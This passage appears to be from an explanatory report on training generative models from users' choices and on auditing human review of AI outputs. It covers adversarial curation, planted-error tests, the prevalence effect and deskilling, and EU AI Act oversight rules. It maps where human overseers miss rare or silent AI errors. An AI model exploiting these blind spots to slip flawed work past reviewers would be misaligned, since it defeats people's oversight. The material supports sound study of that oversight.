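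Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on small pictures from ten classes, such as airplanes, using a program in place of users. When the program was set to favour pictures that looked like airplanes, the model was making almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it was set to favour pictures that an image classifier could identify confidently, whatever their class, some classes still became much more common than others. A selector can therefore make a model less varied without favouring any particular subject, by preferring whatever is easiest to recognise.

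### How real data limits the change

The developer can slow or stop this process by adding pictures that didn't come from the model to the training data. Suppose these original pictures make up half of the data in every round, and 10% of them are glossy. The share of glossy pictures then settles at 14% if users choose from two, 19% if they choose from four and 25% if they choose from very many. The pictures become somewhat more appealing without the plain ones disappearing.

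Ferbach and colleagues prove that when users choose from K pictures, the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the chosen pictures make up less than 1/K of the training data, or a quarter when K is four. The model can also stay within a fixed distance when the share is larger, as the example with half original pictures shows. In the experiment with small pictures, mixing in real pictures kept the ten classes about equally common, and average appeal still rose.

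However, the developer has to know which pictures are original. A new collection from the web may contain many pictures that users of an image generator have already selected, and adding those would strengthen the effect that original pictures were supposed to limit.

### Choosers who want to do harm

A competitor could pay people to choose bad pictures. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the model still shifts toward its real users' preferences if the hostile choosers' preferences correlate positively with them. If the correlation is negative, the pictures' average appeal to real users may fall or fluctuate.

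In the example with two pictures, suppose hostile choosers always take the plain picture when they can. Ordinary users prefer glossy pictures only mildly, so a hostile group of 25% is enough to cancel their influence. With a larger group, glossy pictures become rarer. Choosers who pick at random have a much smaller effect. If a quarter of users did so, the share of glossy pictures would still rise in a given round, but three quarters as fast.

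The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning weak selectors. Random mistakes slow the model's learning, but if selectors consistently prefer wrong answers that look right, the model learns to produce those.

According to Wei and Zhang, real data limits how far hostile choosers can move the model but doesn't change the direction, so it is not a sufficient defence. A company might do better to look for accounts whose choices consistently differ from everyone else's, although this could exclude users with unusual tastes.

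### When people's tastes change

People may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that users' preferences drift towards the model's typical output after each round. It cites evidence that writing with AI changes people's tone and vocabulary, and that a biased writing assistant can shift their opinions.

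If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, the model can end up producing a single kind of output, which could be any of many kinds. A kind that starts with a large enough advantage takes over, and users come to prefer it. A crude version of the example shows that the result can depend heavily on the starting mix. Suppose people choose between two pictures and favor the more common kind two to one. If 51% of pictures are glossy at the start, 98% are glossy after ten rounds, compared with only 2% if the starting share is 49%.

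In the earlier model with fixed tastes, the winner was at least what users had liked best from the beginning. Here, users may end up just as satisfied with a result they wouldn't have chosen at the start, so high ratings don't show that the trained model has learned what people originally wanted.

Wei and colleagues prove that if every round includes enough original data, the process always reaches the same result, wherever the model and the users' tastes began. The developer can influence that result by choosing the original data. The researchers also propose a method for finding a mixture that preserves a required level of variety at the lowest cost. These results are about a mathematical model, and nobody has yet shown how quickly the tastes of real image-generator users change.

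### When the loop is harmless

If the café owner from the beginning likes her menu picture, nothing she learns later will show that she was wrong. For much art and decoration, the goal is for a model to learn what people like, so the results of Ferbach and colleagues are good news.

Even then, the people who choose need tastes similar to those of the people who will use the model. Ferbach and colleagues mention one collection of rated pictures whose documentation warns that most of the raters came from rich Western countries. The model also has to keep enough variety for minority tastes. A café owner who wants plain pictures is worse off if the model has stopped making them, even if most other users are happy.

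Pictures can also contain factual errors that users miss. A user who wants a diagram of the heart for a school leaflet may keep the most attractive of four without noticing that it lacks a valve. Training on that choice then influences how the model draws anatomy as well as how attractive its pictures are, although the user is a good judge only of attractiveness.

Chatbots have this problem on a larger scale, because users rate poems, code and medical advice with the same button. A company could let thumbs-up ratings influence the style of a poem, and use tests or expert checks to train the model on questions where answers can be wrong. Personal advice is harder to judge, since an expert may not know what is right for the user and the user may not find out for months.

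## How to audit a generate-and-select pipeline

An organisation that trains a model on people's choices, or acts on them directly, needs to know how often those choices are right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Auditing that evaluation requires a log of past choices and experts with enough time to grade every candidate, including the rejected ones.

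### Keeping a record of each choice

If a tool keeps only the chosen candidate, nobody can later find out whether a better one was available. For each task, the log should therefore contain:

1. the request and every candidate, including any the person never opened
2. the position of each candidate, with any scores or comments the person saw
3. the machine's first choice
4. the person's pick, or the fact that she rejected everything, and any edits she made afterwards
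5. the time between seeing the candidates and deciding.

If the system doesn't rank its candidates, the log should mark the one it generated first, since a single attempt would have delivered that one. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends that high-risk systems record both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. An auditor can count disagreements from those two records, but also needs the other candidates to calculate the ceiling.

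A very short decision time can show that a reviewer didn't read the output, since no one can read a 400-line patch in five seconds. A long one doesn't show that they read it carefully, because someone who takes 20 minutes to approve a patch may have been away from their desk for most of that time.

### Grading a random sample

The auditor draws tasks at random from the whole log. Starting from complaints would be quicker, but complaints only concern errors that somebody noticed.

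Experts then grade all the candidates for each sampled task, in random order and without knowing which one the person picked or the machine preferred. A grader who knows that a respected colleague chose a candidate may look for reasons to agree. The experts should agree in advance on what counts as right, and two of them should grade part of the sample separately. METR's test with maintainers suggested that even experts often disagree about what is good enough, and their disagreement can easily exceed the selection gain they are trying to measure.

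Grading is the main expense. At 15 minutes per candidate, 400 tasks with four candidates each take 400 hours.

### Calculating the results

The table extends the invented example from the first section to 400 tasks and splits them by how many of the four candidates were right:

| Right candidates | Tasks | Random pick is right, on average | Selector is right | Machine's first choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
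| None | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 80 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Two | 80 | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| Three | 80 | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Four | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All tasks | 400 | 220 (55%) | 240 (60%) | 248 (62%) |

The first and last groups contain no information about the selector's judgement, because any choice gives the same result. On the other 240 tasks she was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick and 62% for the machine. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could mistake a good generator for a good selector. The share of headroom captured, with a random pick as the baseline, avoids this problem because it is 20/120, or 17%, with or without the uninformative tasks.

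The selector did slightly better than the machine when two or three candidates were right, and much worse when only one was. This suggests leaving the hardest tasks to the machine, but nobody knows in advance how many candidates are right. The auditor should therefore also split the results by something known beforehand, such as the type of task or the length of the request. Any pattern found this way should be checked on a new sample, because one group in ten may stand out by luck.

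### How many tasks an audit needs

For each task, the selector's result minus the machine's is 1 if only she was right, −1 if only the machine was right, and 0 otherwise. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error for their average over n tasks is about

1.96 × s / √n

With s = 0.5, 400 tasks give a margin of 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 tasks, and 1 point takes 9,600.

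A standard deviation of 0.5 means that exactly one of the two, the selector or the machine, was right on about a quarter of the tasks. In the example, only the selector was right on 20 tasks and only the machine on 28, so s is about 0.35. Her result is 2 points below the machine's, plus or minus 3.4, so the audit doesn't show which is better. Her gain over a random pick is 5 points, plus or minus 3.3, so she probably has some ability to tell right from wrong. The 15-point deficit on tasks with one right candidate has a margin of error of about 10 points because it comes from only 80 tasks.

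The organisation can compare the selector with the machine by grading only the tasks where she departed from the machine's first choice, since their results are identical on the rest. If she departed from it on 80 of the 400 tasks, the experts need to grade only her pick and the machine's on those 80, which is 160 candidates instead of 1,600. This shows whether overruling the machine helps, though it doesn't measure the ceiling.

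### What cheaper measures miss

Approval rates take no extra work to collect, but they depend on both the quality of the candidates and the reviewer's judgement. Suppose a model's drafts are correct 80% of the time and a reviewer approves 80% of them. She might be approving all the correct drafts and only those, or she might be approving drafts at random, in which case a fifth of those she approves are wrong. If her approval rate falls, she may have become stricter or the model may have become worse.

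Satisfaction is no better a guide, as the experiments with Rietzschel's students and with medical chatbots showed. A low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good or that people don't read them, and a high rate may mean that people rewrite the greeting but leave a wrong figure in place. Revert rates count only the problems that someone notices and undoes, as the software company's data showed.

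A log of clicks and test runs can also look like careful review when the person checked nothing important. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described long exchanges with a coding agent that consisted mainly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". In the second part of the study, 36 people did Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and still felt highly confident. They had either run generic checks that could not reveal the problem or misread the evidence when they had it.

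### Two experiments with the choice itself

Grading past choices shows how good they were but not what caused them. An organisation can learn more about the causes by randomly changing the process for some tasks.

The first experiment is to shuffle the candidates and count how often people pick each position, which needs no expert graders. If position has no influence, each of four positions will get about a quarter of the picks. The first position would get 40% if, on 20% of tasks, people took the first candidate without comparing, and on the other 80% they picked it a quarter of the time. With 400 tasks, luck alone moves the share by only about 4 points in either direction.

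That measures how strong the position bias is, but not whether it does harm, since a weak selector may do better by following the machine's ranking. To find out, an organisation can shuffle the candidates in half of the tasks, keep the machine's order in the rest, and grade the picks from both halves.

The second experiment uses the machine's first choice, without asking a person, on a random share of low-risk tasks. A computer should select these tasks before anyone has seen the candidates, or staff may keep the interesting tasks for themselves. The organisation then compares outcomes, such as complaints or corrections within three months, with those of tasks where a person chose. This can reveal faults that expert graders also overlook, and it shows how much time people save.

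The two groups contain different tasks, which adds noise to the comparison. If about 60% of tasks succeed, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 740 tasks in each group. The earlier example needed fewer than 200 graded tasks because it used the same tasks for both comparisons. The result also applies only to low-risk tasks, since people may be more careful, and more useful, when a mistake would be serious.

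If the machine does well, the organisation may want to send only doubtful tasks to a person. It can't predict how many that will be from the machine's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%.

### Planting known errors

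The third experiment is to slip in candidates that the organisation knows to be wrong and count how many of them the selectors accept. This is most useful when real errors are rare. If 2% of candidates are wrong, experts would have to grade about 3,000 to find 60 wrong ones.

Airports already test their security officers with planted threats. The officers look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag is harmless (*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). Real bombs and guns almost never appear, so a system called *threat image projection* adds pre-recorded images of them to the images of some real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, and that airports also use them to identify officers who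 don't detect enough threats. However, some of the combined images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

A planted mistake in a report or a program can be unrealistic too. A bug that an engineer invents for the test may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes the AI really makes. The audit itself is a better source, because it leaves the organisation with a collection of real wrong candidates. The organisation should plant a random sample of these, since planting only the ones that fooled somebody would make the reviewers look worse than they are. Even then, the test won't measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that the expert graders failed to recognise.

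Crowdsourcing platforms mix *gold questions*, which have known answers, into ordinary work. They use the results to score workers and often tell workers immediately whether they were right.

AESIA suggests a similar "forced error" mode for high-risk AI, which deliberately produces wrong outputs. In its example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, which the doctor has to notice and correct. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to an actual mistake. But people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. An organisation that plants errors in live work needs software that stops an approved planted candidate before anyone can use it. It should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when.

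A small test gives only an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's false acceptance rate. If she accepts none of 60 planted errors, her rate could still be almost 5%, since at a true rate of 5% she would have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). When reviewers accept none of n planted errors, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n, so it takes 300 errors without a miss to show that the rate is below about 1%. If she accepts three of the 60, the plausible range is roughly 1% to 14%.

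### Why people miss rare errors

The number of planted errors can change how carefully people look. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported it for visual searches in 2005. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites their later study of newly trained airport screeners, who missed rare targets too.

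Part of the effect arises because a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject less readily when wrong candidates are rare. Suppose she gives each candidate a suspicion score, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for right candidates, a mean of 2 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If half of all candidates are wrong, her best policy is to reject everything above 1, which accepts 16% of the wrong candidates and rejects 16% of the right ones. If only 5% are wrong, her best policy is to reject only candidates above about 2.5. She then rejects fewer than 1% of the right candidates but accepts 68% of the wrong ones, although she is just as good at telling them apart. This policy is reasonable only if accepting a wrong candidate does no more harm than rejecting a right one.

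In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students decided whether pictures showed cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority of seven judgements slightly increased the miss rate, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when people are wrong more than half the time.

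As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer and the prevalence effect should become stronger. Reviewers may also stop checking. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research on automation in which operators checked a system less as its failure rate fell. Suppose an AI's error rate drops from 20% to 2%, and its reviewer's false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 60%. Out of 1,000 candidates, she now accepts 12 wrong ones instead of 40, but she would have accepted only four if her false acceptance rate had stayed at 20%. She also catches eight errors instead of 160, which may no longer justify her time.

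### Whether planted errors keep people alert

Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. One third of the images were gold questions, which had known labels and gave users immediate feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of the gold questions. When they appeared in 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

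A different remedy avoided most of that cost. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers used the gold questions to correct their estimates with the formula

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original estimate and q the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 66%. Groups of nine who gave yes-or-no answers had missed 28% of the cancerous cells when 20% of the gold cells were cancerous. With the same gold questions, correcting first each person's probabilities and then the group's average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting only the individual estimates made people miss more, so the correction to the group's average was essential.

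An organisation could therefore ask reviewers how likely a candidate is to be wrong, as well as whether they approve it. It would still need enough cases with known answers to make the correction, and software patches vary much more than blood cells do.

Planting enough errors to change reviewers' expectations adds a lot of review work. If 2% of real candidates are wrong, raising the error rate that reviewers see to 20% takes 225 planted errors for every 1,000 real candidates, which gives them 22.5% more to review. It also makes the measured miss rate too low, because people who see many errors will miss a smaller share of them than they would in ordinary work. Planting few errors is better for measurement. At one planted error per 100 real candidates, a test with 60 planted errors takes 6,000 real candidates, which a busy team may review in a few months.

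Planted errors can also reveal a loss of skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that a better automated checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its staff in practice. In their hypothetical example, an organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. They also cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort may explain some of the drop. If reviewers normally see an AI's comments, an audit should include some planted errors that they review without those comments.

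### When the auditors are weak judges too

Everything so far assumes that someone can eventually say which candidates were right, but even experts may not know this for a marketing plan or a new mathematical proof.

Sometimes the organisation can judge a choice by waiting for the outcome, such as whether a forecast proves right or what a patient's biopsy shows. It should record in advance which outcome will count and when it will check, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. Waiting usually reveals only how the chosen candidate did, though. To learn about the rejected ones, the organisation has to use some of them, for example by giving a few randomly chosen customers the campaign that the director turned down.

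When waiting doesn't help, experts may still be able to confirm a specific error that they would not have found by themselves. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built an AI system on this idea, called OSVerify, for mathematical proofs:

1. One model splits a proof into parts, and the parts into smaller parts, and looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole.
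2. A second check considers each alleged error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The system rejects a proof if this check confirms at least one serious error. Experts review the rest.

The researchers call this *one-sided* because it treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so the filter must reject very few of them, and within that limit it should remove as many invalid ones as possible. If a share p of the proofs is valid, the number that experts must review for each valid one they receive is

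1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

where TNR is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects and FNR the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. Suppose 5% of proofs are valid and the filter may lose 5% of those. Using the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured on university competition problems, an expert would have to review:

| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Reviews per valid proof |
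|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0 |
| Votes by an AI judge on the whole proof | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 3.1 |

On average over three collections of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer with the extra training. The researchers chose the rejection threshold using the test proofs' correct labels, so these figures show what the filter can achieve with a well-chosen threshold. A new user would have to set the threshold from a small sample of proofs known to be valid.

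The main comparison supports the idea behind the system. On research-level problems, the same model judged specific alleged errors much better than whole proofs, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for the errors and 0.68 for the proofs.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after corrections. In a separate paper on a number theory conjecture, it found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed.

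An auditor could run an error-finding tool on every candidate in a sample, whether or not the selector picked it, and have experts confirm or dismiss each error the tool reports. If the experts confirm only real errors, the number of faulty candidates they find is a minimum, because candidates without a confirmed error may still be wrong.

These hidden errors can distort the selection gain. In the first section's example, 40% of the selector's picks were wrong, compared with 45% of random picks. If the audit detects 70% of the wrong candidates in both groups, the measured gain is 3.5 points instead of 5. But the errors the selector missed may also be the hardest for the auditors to find. If the auditors detect only half of those, but still detect 70% of the errors among random picks, the selector's picks will seem right 80% of the time and random picks 68.5%. The measured gain is then 11.5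 points, more than twice the real gain.

To reduce this risk, the tool that proposes errors should use a different model from the one that wrote the candidates. The organisation should also test the experts by giving them false criticisms of candidates known to be right. An expert who confirms most of these is a weak selector of criticisms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples, including software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The requirement doesn't apply to choosing a picture for a menu.

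The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's text on oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

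These rules don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on July 27, 2026. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

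The Act also gives little guidance on how to show that oversight works. Gan and Gan point out that Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't specify how to maintain or verify that competence once AI does the routine work. Other professions have more specific rules. In the United States, for example, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

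*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, but that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody has defined "safe enough". Some proposed checks do not measure effectiveness. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes confirming that an operator can take control and that the system keeps an audit trail, but a system could pass both checks even if its operator approved every error.

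Research gives little reason to assume, without testing, that human oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found examples of people catching a machine's errors, but training them or showing them confidence scores didn't consistently help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Green (2022), whose work suggests that people sometimes can't perform the oversight asked of them. It also warns that a badly designed process can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

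Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Measuring that directly would mean removing the overseer from some decisions at random, which few people would accept for loans or medical treatment. An organisation can instead replay past cases with known outcomes, plant errors in a test environment, and compare the overseers' decisions with what the system would have done alone.
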